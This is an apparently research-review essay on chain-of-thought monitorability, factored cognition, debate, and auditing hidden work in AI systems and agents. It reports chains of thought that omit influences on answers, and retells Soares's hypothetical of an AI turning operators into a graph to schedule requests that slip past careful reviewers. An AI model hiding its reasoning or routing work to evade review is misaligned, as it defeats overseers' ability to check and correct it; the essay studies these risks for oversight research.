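When OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". In the monitorability tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and tries to answer questions about what Astra did, such as which steps it took to solve a problem or whether a change to the prompt influenced its answer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to chains of thought that are shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty, and so leave out evidence the second model needs.

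That explanation is mildly reassuring, since much but not all of the gap between the two models disappears when their texts are equally long. In one set of health questions, a controlled change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought looked independent of the change, even at greater lengths. Astra's final answers to the same questions mentioned the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. The chain of thought, which people read to find out how the model reached its answer, sometimes omitted an influence that the final answer mentioned.

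AISI found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Outsiders often see only summaries of this reasoning, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a wider trend in which several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Pachocki has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", in an essay quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

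### Finding and filling the gaps

Researchers have tried to detect skipped steps directly. PRMBench, a 2025 test for step graders, includes a missing necessary condition among its nine error types. That year, Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for unacknowledged leaps in solutions to hard competition problems. They had a model pick out the steps each answer depended on and question each one. They found answers that a model had presented as proved but had reached by an illogical shortcut.

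Other methods supply the missing steps. Xu and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2025), deleted steps from complete solutions and trained a model to find and fill the gaps. They then used the model to repair existing collections of worked solutions. Models trained on the repaired solutions did up to 5.87% better at maths than models trained on the originals, so skipped steps can make solutions less useful for training even when every written step is correct.

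A formal proof checker such as Lean is stricter and would accept step 2 only if a person or program supplied a proof of it, however short. This is the most complete remedy available, but it works only where someone can state the whole problem in formal language.

These methods repair the solution but don't reveal what the model did, because an inserted case analysis is a valid reason for step 2 whether or not the model used it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) try to change the model instead. They add a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output, which requires no human labels or judge model. They tested it on three models whose reasoning text had become less informative, in one case because the model had been trained to compress it, and monitorability improved in all three.

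But a chain of thought can have high mutual information with the output without being a complete argument. One consisting of "the only solution is p = 3" lets a reader predict the final answer perfectly but omits the two cases.

### When does unwritten reasoning matter?

A sceptic can reply that a model's reasoning could never all be written down. The forward pass that reads the question already does a lot of computation, and each later pass in a chain of thought does far more than one token can express. A model pressed to write everything down might choose an answer first and then write a plausible justification for it. People skip steps too, and a mathematician who writes "clearly" instead of proving a step has usually done nothing wrong. On this view, unwritten computation isn't a fault, and researchers would do better to develop tools for reading a model's internal states.

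The first part of this seems right. No existing language model comes close to writing everything down, though whether a task can be fully split into inspected steps is a separate question. The proposed alternative is less certain. Redwood Research supports work on it but doubts that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow. OpenAI is investigating it as one of several options.

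For the problem about primes, the gap hardly matters. Anyone who doubts step 2 can check the two cases in a minute, and the theorem is true even if the model guessed it. The same goes for a program with a complete specification or a proof in Lean. But in a maths lesson, the missing cases matter because they are what the student came to learn.

Reasoning outside the graded steps matters most when people use the written steps to predict how the model will behave on questions they can't check. Suppose a model recommends a treatment partly because the patient said they preferred it, but its chain of thought lists only medical reasons. A doctor could confirm that every listed reason is true and still not know that a patient with the same illness and a different preference would get different advice. Limiting the opaque depth would not prevent this, because it takes very little computation for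 one remark to change the recommendation.

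## Can a task always be split so that no part does unexamined work?

A model that writes out its reasoning still sees the whole problem at every step, so any step can rely on work that nobody checked. Factored cognition is stricter. It gives each step to a separate worker, either a person or a language model, who sees only a small piece of the problem and returns an answer that someone else can check.

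Ought (2022), a research organisation that has worked on the idea for years, uses the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. One worker might make the question precise while another searches for studies. Others would answer narrow questions about each study, such as whether it was a randomised trial and whether its subjects resembled the person asking. A last worker would summarise the studies that pass these checks. Anyone who doubts the advice can find the answer it depends on and check it against the study.

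Paul Christiano, who developed much of the theory, wanted a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for a person to mark. In his proposal, a person breaks a question into parts, the current model answers the parts, and the combined answer becomes a training example for the next model. People only have to approve answers they could have put together themselves with help. The idealised version is HCH, in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* explains that the name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

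Ought gives two reasons for supervising the process rather than the outcome. For some questions, such as the effects of a vaccine over several decades, the outcome won't arrive in time to train on. For others, a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to game the measure of success than to succeed. Ought also expects constant pressure to retrain all the parts together on the final result. That retraining could pull the parts away from their assigned jobs, as in the football system.

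All this requires somebody to split the question well. Ought says the designer can do it, or the system itself, because "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." But then someone has to examine that subtask too.

### Does ordinary thinking already come in pieces?

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, starts from mental arithmetic. Most people don't see the answer to 12 × 17 at once, so they think of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and then 170 + 34. Harth argues that hard thinking consists largely of single mental steps that each produce another question. This also happens with less well-defined problems. Someone choosing a present usually thinks "what are her hobbies?" before thinking of any present. If Harth is right, workers who divide a problem among themselves are only sharing steps that one person would take anyway.

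Something still had to produce "10 × 17", and people can't inspect how their own minds did it. Harth doubts that HCH would be superintelligent, largely because choosing the next question may be most of the work. In a toy model from the essays, each answered question increases a thinker's understanding by a fixed proportion. If that proportion is 10%, ten questions multiply understanding by 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by almost 14,000. A single person who thinks for years benefits from this compounding, but a worker with one hour gets through perhaps ten questions and receives only short answers from the helpers, however much they learned.

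The worker can ask a helper what to ask next, but the helper starts without the worker's understanding, so answering may be as hard as the original problem. Nobody has measured the 10%, and real progress is far less smooth. Still, the model shows that a list of subquestions leaves out the operation of deciding what to ask in light of the last answer, so whoever writes the questions ends up doing it.

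### Considerations that fall between the questions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that people can divide many jobs, since assembly lines exist. But he argues that a plan to solve AI alignment by dividing it up fails if it contains even one subproblem that people can't divide without missing some crucial consideration.

Suppose a hospital asks one worker whether a new drug works, another whether it is safe and a third whether it is affordable, and all three correctly answer yes. The drug makes patients drowsy for an hour, which did no harm in trials where they stayed overnight. But this hospital would give it to outpatients just before they drive home. The missing operation is noticing a consideration that none of the three questions covers. That work falls to whoever wrote the questions or combines the answers or, if they miss it, to a nurse who sees a drowsy patient in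 the car park.

Theorists of AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, assign this operation to a specific component. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines a "one-step aggregator", fixed in advance, that accepts or rejects each proposed way of splitting a question x into subquestions y₁ to y_q. If it accepts a split, it must return the correct answer to x whenever it receives correct answers to all the subquestions. The hospital's aggregator would therefore have to reject the three questions above. The definition specifies what a good split requires but doesn't explain how to build an aggregator for hospital drugs, which is where Wentworth expects trouble.

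One critic replied to Wentworth that companies achieve things no individual could, largely by dividing the work. Wentworth answered that a hundred people put in a hundred times the hours, and that factored cognition requires each person's task to be small and simple. Another critic argued that companies are inefficient mainly because employees want different things, which copies of one person would not. Wentworth thinks moving information between people is at least as big a problem as conflicting goals.

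An example from the same discussion supports him. During the pandemic, a group of housemates who trusted one another to be honest still spent hours each week negotiating rules about what was safe. They stopped negotiating once each person could do as they liked, provided they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million risk of infection. The housemates had meant well, but they hadn't known how much a walk with friends was worth to somebody else. The example also shows that a well-chosen message, in this case a price, can replace a lot of shared context.

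### Watchers who have left the room

A reply to Harth compares factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving, so you aren't there if something comes up later that you could have corrected. On this view, a person's knowledge works more like colleagues who sit quietly until they hear something relevant. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because they will remember exceptions, such as file paths, when they matter. A system of separate reports lacks an operation for interrupting. The worker who reads the reports might do that work if they happen to know about file paths, but otherwise nobody does it.

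Reports are enough when the designer knows what the next worker will need. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a simulated household in which one agent explores and another moves things. The explorer's whole report can be "egg 2, found at: countertop 1", because the second agent needs little else. But such a report leaves out anything unexpected the explorer noticed.

Keeping one agent on the whole task also has a drawback. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models a language model's chance of failing at a step as depending on how much text it has to attend to. Suppose the task description takes 1,000 tokens and each step adds 500. After a hundred steps, a single agent is reading about 50,000 tokens. If a fresh agent takes over every ten steps with an 800-token summary, none reads more than about 7,000. However, the paper also assumes that each agent uses some of its thinking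 budget to write the summary.

### Can small steps reproduce an insight?

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers on each side of one house, x, add up to the same total. Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer would be a continued fraction, and he gave one that solved the whole class of such problems.

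Checking an answer to the puzzle is easy to split between two workers. The condition simplifies to 2x² = n(n + 1). For x = 204 and n = 288, one worker can confirm that 2 × 204² is 83,232, and the other can confirm that 288 × 289 is also 83,232. Neither needs to know why someone would think to use a continued fraction.

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* accepts that explicit verbal steps can verify such results but doubts that they can reproduce the intuition behind them. The missing operation here is coming up with the idea. Christiano's plan seems to require this operation, because HCH is supposed to know whatever the AI system it supervises knows, even if that system reasons like Ramanujan.

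One reply is that Ramanujan's thinking had something in common with that of other brilliant mathematicians, so copies of today's best could imitate him. That may preserve the capability, but it puts the intuition inside a single worker, where nobody examines it. Another reply is that HCH could take the AI system apart and work out why its intuitions succeed. This might take far more work than running the system did, because someone may first have to invent the theory that explains it. In a more modest version of the plan, HCH would refuse to rely on any computation it can't understand with a set amount of work. This is safer, but it could mean discarding the best ideas.

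Harth is more hopeful about debate because the debaters arrive with the argument already divided and the judge needs to check only the disputed piece. In one of Harth's examples, a proof in advanced algebra includes the claim λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which someone who has never heard of an eigenvalue can check. The idea for the proof still comes from one unexamined mind, but the judge doesn't have to take the proof on trust.

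### What happened when people tried it

Ought's first experiments used human participants. Ought (2018) reports seven one-hour sessions in which 7 to 10 people broke questions into smaller ones, about 50 hours of work in all. The organisation called these sessions exploratory and did not present them as substantial evidence for or against the idea. The following year it switched from having people break down problems to having them check work that experts had already broken down.

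Ought (2020) describes the most informative of these experiments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw only one step, such as a subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

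The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, so rejecting every claim would get 25 right. With no argument to look at, the judges were guessing. With the two-level arguments and the most favourable scoring rule, the system got 34 right, accepting 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results. Under another rule, which they used to study the mistakes, the system got 28 right, accepting 9 false claims and rejecting 12 true ones.

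In 8 of the 9 cases where the system accepted a false claim, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political* statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None established that the politics were the reason for the excitement, and the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history.

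The rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, so the second expert had no way to point out that something was missing from the argument. In program synthesis terms, the objection was inexpressible. The judges had to notice the gap themselves, and they mostly missed it. Ought proposed letting rebutters write explanations as well, which would supply the missing primitive, but did not test the change in this experiment.

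It was a small experiment with inexperienced judges and short arguments, so it can't settle whether factored cognition works. It also didn't test whether people with little context can split a task, because the experts who built the arguments had read the whole review.

### A million steps without an error

Language models have since gone much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small model solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Each call to the model received only the instructions, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

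The system repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts agree with each other (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins by k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts, it has almost no chance of completing a million steps unaided. With k = 3, the chance of an error at each step falls to about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. The system also discarded overly long or badly formatted answers, which tended to be the confused ones, and it finished with no errors.

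However, every prompt contained the solving strategy. If the previous move didn't move the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. The word "clockwise" also contains some of the solution, because with an odd number of disks the smallest would have to move counterclockwise for the tower to finish on the same peg. The designers had therefore done all the planning, and in each call the model only had to compare a few disks and copy out a position correctly.

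Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish insight from execution and meant to test only execution. They also point out that language models given no strategy most often suggest the same one, so a model could probably have supplied it. The result is excellent evidence that voting makes small, well-defined steps reliable, but it isn't evidence that a system can find such steps in a problem nobody has solved. The paper leaves open whether there are important problems that no one can feasibly divide this way.

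### When isolated steps get stuck

A similar puzzle shows what is lost when the steps are separated. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 with 13 pieces a side, far fewer than a million. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again put the strategy in the prompt, gave each step to a separate call and took votes. With OpenAI's o4-mini, this method solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13.

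Most steps were easy, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a piece while copying a long row of the same colour. Voting makes such steps worse. By the formula above, if the right answer comes up 40% of the time, it wins the vote only 23% of the time. When a wrong answer wins, the next call starts from the wrong board, and no later step restores the missing piece.

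Pushkin and Abbé fixed this by making the steps less separate. When the votes on a step disagree, the model generates eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before, and the method pools the overlapping predictions for the disputed step. With 13 pieces a side, this solved 76% of runs, compared with none without pooling, but used nearly five times as many tokens. One model, GPT-5.2, did better on larger puzzles when it could choose how many moves to make per call.

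This supports the reply to Harth about watchers, at least for puzzles. A second look from a different starting point catches errors that repeated looks from the same one don't. But as with the counting modules, it becomes harder to say which component did what.

### Who does the splitting?

A few systems also have the models split the task. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, while other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six digits. The splitting was therefore assigned and checked, but a vote can only choose among the proposals, so it won't reveal something that all of them omit. Multiplication is also an easy test of whether any task can be split, since the model's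 training data must include many examples of people breaking it down.

Models seem to need teaching to split less familiar work. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) had models delegate the reading of long documents to copies of themselves, and found that they were generally bad at it without training. Trial and error with rewards was too weak to find good strategies on a modest budget. The researchers instead trained the model on examples of strategies they had chosen, such as dividing a document and merging the results when order doesn't matter, or working through it in sequence when it does. The trained model then picked and combined these strategies itself, but people had decided what a good split looks like.

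Some of the work may also be hard to split. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, from one with 494 million parameters to a frontier model. All nine scored the same on the subtasks that the designers had separated out, but on the one task that did not decompose, the score still depended on the model. The paper presents decomposition mainly as a way to save money, which it is, but the results also show that the designers had already done the thinking for the separated subtasks and left the rest to the model.

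Splitting a task cannot remove all unexamined work. Every worker does some of its work internally, whether that is an hour of a person's thought or one pass through a network, and making the pieces smaller moves more of the work into choosing and combining them. A more realistic aim is for every piece of unexamined work to produce something that another worker can check. Long multiplication and proofs allow this. For the hospital's drug, it would require someone who can tell whether the list of questions is complete.

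### Can a function return after a designer leaves it out?

The missing operations discussed so far are ones that designers would want an agent to have. Some safety proposals deliberately leave out an operation, such as pursuing long-term goals or deceiving people. This fails if the agent can rebuild the operation from the ones it still has, as a program with no multiply operation can multiply by adding in a loop.

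In 2019, Eric Drexler proposed that very capable AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, and no unified agent pursuing goals of its own. One service might design a bridge and another check the design, while people decide whether to build it. This design leaves out the pursuit of an open-ended goal across all the services, and people and institutions would do whatever part of that work is needed. Ought adds that each service has a clear role from the outside but is still trained on outcomes, so its inner workings are no easier to examine than those of any other network.

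Drexler's proposal works only if bounded services are about as useful as a unified agent and whoever connects them doesn't create such an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen had already challenged the first premise in 2016. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so competition favours systems that act for themselves. Systems that choose their own data, experiments and computations should also learn faster than those that don't. Gwern therefore expects developers to keep adding agency because it gives their systems an advantage.

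The first half of that argument has held up fairly well. Agents with a shell usually outperform agents with narrow tools, and Claude Code's automatic mode spares the user most approvals. But a system can act on its own and still stop when the job is done, so Drexler can accept agents that run for a week on a fixed budget. To refute him, someone would have to show that teams of bounded services consistently do worse than a unified agent with the same computing power, or that they match it only by adding a component that carries its goals over from one job to the next. Gwern's argument would look weaker if businesses kept using advisory tools even when they were free to replace them.

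Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries about what happens when training removes an operation. He tells a story, which he admits is unlikely in its details, about an AI system trained to drop any line of thought that leads towards deceiving its developers. The system sends experiments to a laboratory and finds that long sets of instructions cause delays. The delays happen because people review the instructions, but the training cuts off the system's reasoning whenever it approaches that fact. A general troubleshooting routine detects the interruption and applies a method that has worked on other stuck problems, restating the problem abstractly. The operators become points in a graph, weighted by how carefully each one checks. The system solves the graph and gets an innocent-looking schedule in which it sends a dozen short requests first, then the long one on a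 particular weekday. The schedule avoids careful review, although no single step looked deceptive.

In Soares's story, general problem-solving skills do the work of the removed operation. This requires that deceiving the operators helps the system reach its goal, that training suppresses certain thoughts without changing that fact, and that developers can't remove the skills that get around the suppression without making the system useless. Soares sees two ways out. Developers could build a system for which deception really wouldn't help, or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when its skills combine to get around the training.

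One response is to monitor what the system does as well as what it thinks. Comparing the schedule with the staff rota might reveal that the long requests always reach the least careful reviewer. Factored cognition alone helps less and could make things worse. If one worker draws the graph, another solves it and a third writes the schedule, the second sees only points and weights and has no reason to object. Each worker's answer passes its check, but nobody is assigned to examine what the whole plan does.

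Researchers could test this directly by training a model not to exploit inattentive reviewers when a task describes them in words, then giving it tasks where the same opportunity appears only after the model has turned the problem into a scheduling puzzle. They would also give it matching tasks where exploiting the reviewers gained it nothing. If the behaviour returned only where it helped the model, and arose through the puzzle, that would be strong evidence for Soares. Existing results are only suggestive. GPT-5's honesty about missing files often did not extend to missing download tools, but training can fall short in that way even when the model isn't recombining its skills cleverly.

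## How can an audit find a missing operation?

An audit for missing operations tries to establish which component, if any, performs each operation the task requires. Someone may need to check that no other part of the system has taken over an omitted operation, whether the designer left it out by accident or on purpose.

To tell apart systems that give the same answers but divide the work differently, an auditor has to inspect or change what passes between the components. The final score can't reveal the difference, however many questions the test contains. Suppose one component turns the input x into f(x), and the next turns that into the answer g(f(x)). If the first component then applies a reversible change h to its output, and the second undoes h before doing its usual work, every answer stays the same, and so does the accuracy on any set of questions. Work can also move in less tidy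 ways without changing any answer, as when "find" takes over the sorting.

### Checking each component's output

The simplest test is to measure faithfulness by comparing each component's output with what it should be, as Subramanian and colleagues did. They supplied the correct program for every example so that errors caused by choosing the wrong steps wouldn't be attributed to a module.

A mismatch shows that a component isn't doing its assigned job. To find out what it does instead, the auditor has to look for a pattern in the mismatches.

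A match can also be misleading. In the picture experiments, any box with a probability above 0.5 counted as selected, so the scores would not reveal the kind of leakage found in concept models. Even when an output is correct, the next component may not use it. The "reader", for example, learned to answer from memory instead of from the passage.

Someone also has to know the correct output, which is easy for "find touchdowns" but much harder for an agent whose job is to "plan".

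### Replacing an output with the correct one

An auditor can also intervene by correcting one component's output, as with the concept models. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) does this with a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chooses the caption that fits best. Paid workers corrected one component's output, the researchers fed the correction into the rest of the system, and workers then rated the new caption.

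Correcting the detector improved the results by 18%, correcting the language model by 3%, and correcting the reranker by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. The language model's gain may be small partly because the workers removed bad captions from its list but didn't add better ones.

To find absorbed work, an auditor mainly looks for corrections that make the answer worse. If "find" has learned to return only the longest touchdown, correcting its output to include all three makes the answer worse because the next component relied on "find" to pick the longest.

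But a correction can make the output worse for other reasons. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly included the word "computer". Removing it made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person. The designers had trained these components separately, so end-task training can't have moved any work between them.

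Retraining the later component on the corrected outputs doesn't always help either. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) describes cases where an earlier model improves and the retrained later model gets worse. This can happen when the later model can only separate its inputs with a straight line but the improved inputs need a curve, or when it has too few examples to learn from the improved inputs.

Sometimes a single correction changes nothing because several components contributed to the error. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had given "blender" a middling score of 0.57, the language model had built an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker had chosen that sentence. Nushi and colleagues therefore recommend testing combinations of corrections as well as single ones.

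### An invented example

Knowing which questions get worse is often more informative than knowing how many do. An invented pipeline has two trained components: "find", which returns a list of items from a passage, and "answer", which turns the question and the list into a reply. It has no "sort". An auditor asks it 50 questions that call for a count and 50 that call for the longest item. The system gets 45 of each right, so nothing looks wrong.

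The auditor now replaces the output of "find" with the correct full list for every question. The system still answers 45 counting questions correctly, but only 15 "longest" questions. Overall accuracy drops from 90% to 60%.

"Answer" can evidently read the corrected lists, because it still counts their items. The "longest" questions have lost the step that narrows the list to one item by length, which counting never needed. "Find" must have been doing that, so the missing operation is "sort". If the lists have about three items each, picking one at random would get 16 or 17 questions right, which suggests that "answer" doesn't compare lengths.

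Two further checks would make this more certain. Feeding the original output of "find" back in by the same method should leave both scores at 45, which would rule out a fault in the method. Feeding in only the longest item should bring the "longest" score back to about 45. The auditor should also compare the results question by question, because gains and losses can cancel out and leave the total at 45.

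Other results would have meant something else:

| Counts right (of 50) | "Longest" right (of 50) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | "Find" was picking out the longest item |
| 45 | 45 | "Answer" compares the lengths itself |
| 49 | 49 | "Answer" compares the lengths, and "find" was making ordinary mistakes |
| 20 | 20 | "Answer" can't use the corrected lists, perhaps because it had adapted to the faulty ones |

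The design lacks "sort" in each of the first three rows, but in the second and third, "answer" does the sorting. Correcting the output of "find" can't reveal this, so the auditor also has to test "answer".

### Taking something away

An auditor can test "answer" by hiding information that only the suspected operation needs. If blanking out the lengths lowers accuracy on the "longest" questions but not on the counting questions, "answer" was probably comparing lengths. The test works only if the lengths can't be recovered from somewhere else, such as the passage or the order of the list.

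This test has a different weakness depending on whether the information is hidden before or after training. If the auditor hides it from a system that is already trained, a component may fail just because the input looks unfamiliar. If the designer restricts a component before training, as with the counter that couldn't see the picture, the auditor is testing a different system, in which the work may have moved elsewhere. Cutting a component's capacity usually means retraining, so it has this second problem too.

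An auditor can also remove a component altogether. If nothing changes, something else may have been doing its job, as when "find dogs" has absorbed the filtering. But removal can miss work that two components are both able to do, since each can cover for the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) deals with this by combining removal with its opposite, which is restoring one part in a system where the relevant parts are broken. The combination distinguishes three arrangements, named after logic gates:

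| How two parts produce a result | Break one part in a working system | Restore one part when both are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Full recovery |
| Both are necessary (AND) | Failure | No recovery |
| Each contributes a share (ADDER) | Partial loss | Partial recovery |

If "find" and "answer" can both sort, stopping just one of them from sorting has no effect, so an auditor who tests them only one at a time will conclude that neither sorts.

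"Removing" part of a neural network can also mean setting its output to zero, replacing it with an average, or swapping in its output from another example. *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that the choice of method can decide the result. If a part always outputs the same number on a task, setting it to zero may ruin the answer and make the part look important, even though its output doesn't depend on the question. Swapping in its output from another example changes nothing.

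### Measuring what is left over

In many systems, nobody assigned jobs to the parts, so researchers divide the trained network into understandable pieces themselves. They can then measure how much of the computation those pieces fail to cover.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a language model arrived at one particular token. To draw one, the researchers train a substitute for part of each layer, built from up to 30 million "features". Each feature responds to something that people can often name, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6. The features reproduce a layer's output only approximately, so the method adds the difference back as an "error node". An error node affects later nodes but has no inputs, because nothing in the graph explains where it came from.

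Two scores measure how much the error nodes matter. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through the graph all the way back to the prompt. For one example prompt, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because gaps accumulate along a path. If every node got 80% of its input from explained nodes, only 64% of the influence along a two-link path would be explained.

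People can't read a graph with thousands of nodes, so the researchers also delete the less important ones, which lowers the scores further. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

Error nodes show how much is missing and roughly where, but not which operation it is. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

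However, some of what the features miss has a regular structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied the errors of a closely related method and found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the network's activations.

An explanation with a small leftover can still be incomplete, because the scores cover only what the method tries to explain. Attribution graphs don't try to explain the model's attention, which determines what information it moves from one word to another. When the model had to choose the year World War II ended, it correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but left out how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. That step isn't an error node, so neither score counts it as missing.

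A stricter check, which *an evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* takes from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, damages the explanation and the real model in the same way. Let M be the whole model, C the parts that supposedly do the task, and K any selection of parts from C. The check computes

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

where F is performance on the task. Suppose C and M both score 90. After the removal of K, C scores 40 and M scores 80. Something outside C must be able to do much of K's work, so the list of parts was incomplete. A thorough check would try every possible K, which is rarely feasible.

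Unlike all these measures, opaque serial depth gives an upper bound on how long a chain of hidden computation could be, but can't detect one.

### Reading the records of agents

An audit of agents in everyday use usually starts with a transcript of what each agent wrote and did. Reviewing transcripts by hand is slow. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), people spent 20 to 24 minutes on each of 170 failed runs, or 62.5 hours in all. Reviewers also sometimes disagree about what went wrong. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), agreement between annotators was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

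Reviewers also have to choose the right transcripts. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without an error message, so searching for error messages will miss those runs. Absorbed work usually produces the right answer, so reviewers need to read successful runs too.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known list of multi-agent failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied 150 transcripts closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faulty system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. They then applied the list to more than 1,600 transcripts from seven systems.

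None of the 14 kinds is "no tool exists for this". Barke and colleagues do have that category, "Intent Not Supported", but it was the main cause in only 6 of their 170 failed runs, judging by the published percentages. That probably understates the problem, because each run gets only one cause. If an agent has no tool for downloading a file and makes up the contents, a reviewer could reasonably record the failure as invented information.

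A GPT-5 judge reviewing a set of customer-service runs never correctly identified an unsupported request, but only two of the runs involved one, and it judged each of those three times.

### How well can models find the faulty step?

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that when the Who&When benchmark for this task appeared in 2025, the reported accuracy at identifying the step was 25.5% on one set of runs and 8.8% on the other. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of each step. The table also includes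 results from Barke and colleagues, whose judge receives a list of the rules each step broke.

| Runs | Method | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, about 9 steps | Five recent models | 43 to 52 |
| Who&When, about 29 steps | Five recent models | 25 to 39 |
| Who&When Pro, with planted errors | RecordRoute | 90.9 |
| TraceElephant, with natural errors | RecordRoute | 27.1 |
| Customer service, median 36 steps | AgentRx | 42.7 |
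| Cloud incidents, median 3 steps | AgentRx | 82.5 |

The five recent models named the right agent more often, in 57% to 82% of cases. All their scores on the longer runs are multiples of 1/28, so the test probably included only 28 such runs. If so, the difference between 25% and 39% is four runs.

RecordRoute's two scores differ so much partly because the test with planted errors is easier. Its runs average 6 steps, while runs with natural errors average 27, and there were 6,257 planted failures to learn from but only 218 natural ones.

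Planted errors can leave traces in the wording of a step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the eight systems in Who&When Pro. A classifier given the reasoning from one step at a time, without the task or the other steps, identified the faulty step in 100% of runs from one system and 95% from the other. In one of those runs, the agent declared that a book was ready to be placed before it had found one. A person would need the earlier steps to notice this error, but the classifier relied on common words such as "already" and "now".

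In the system where the classifier was always right, the reasoning text also stopped after the planted error. Xu and Gao trained judges on these runs that scored at least 99.7%, but the scores fell by 31 to 99 points when reasoning was filled in for the later steps. On a different benchmark, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 65.7% of planted errors but 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Results on planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work on a deployed agent.

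Zheng and colleagues suggest that models contain more information about failures than their answers show. When asked directly, a small Qwen model found the faulty step in 12.7% of the shorter runs. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations found it in 47.6%. Some of the gain may come from learning what faulty steps typically look like, because the classifier was trained on labelled runs and the model had no training for the direct question. Even so, the activations clearly contain useful information that the model's answers don't.

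### Replaying a run with one change

Replaying a run avoids the need for labels. The auditor goes back to one step, changes it and checks whether the outcome changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose its action at that step again and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. So far its evidence comes from artificial cases where the cause is known.

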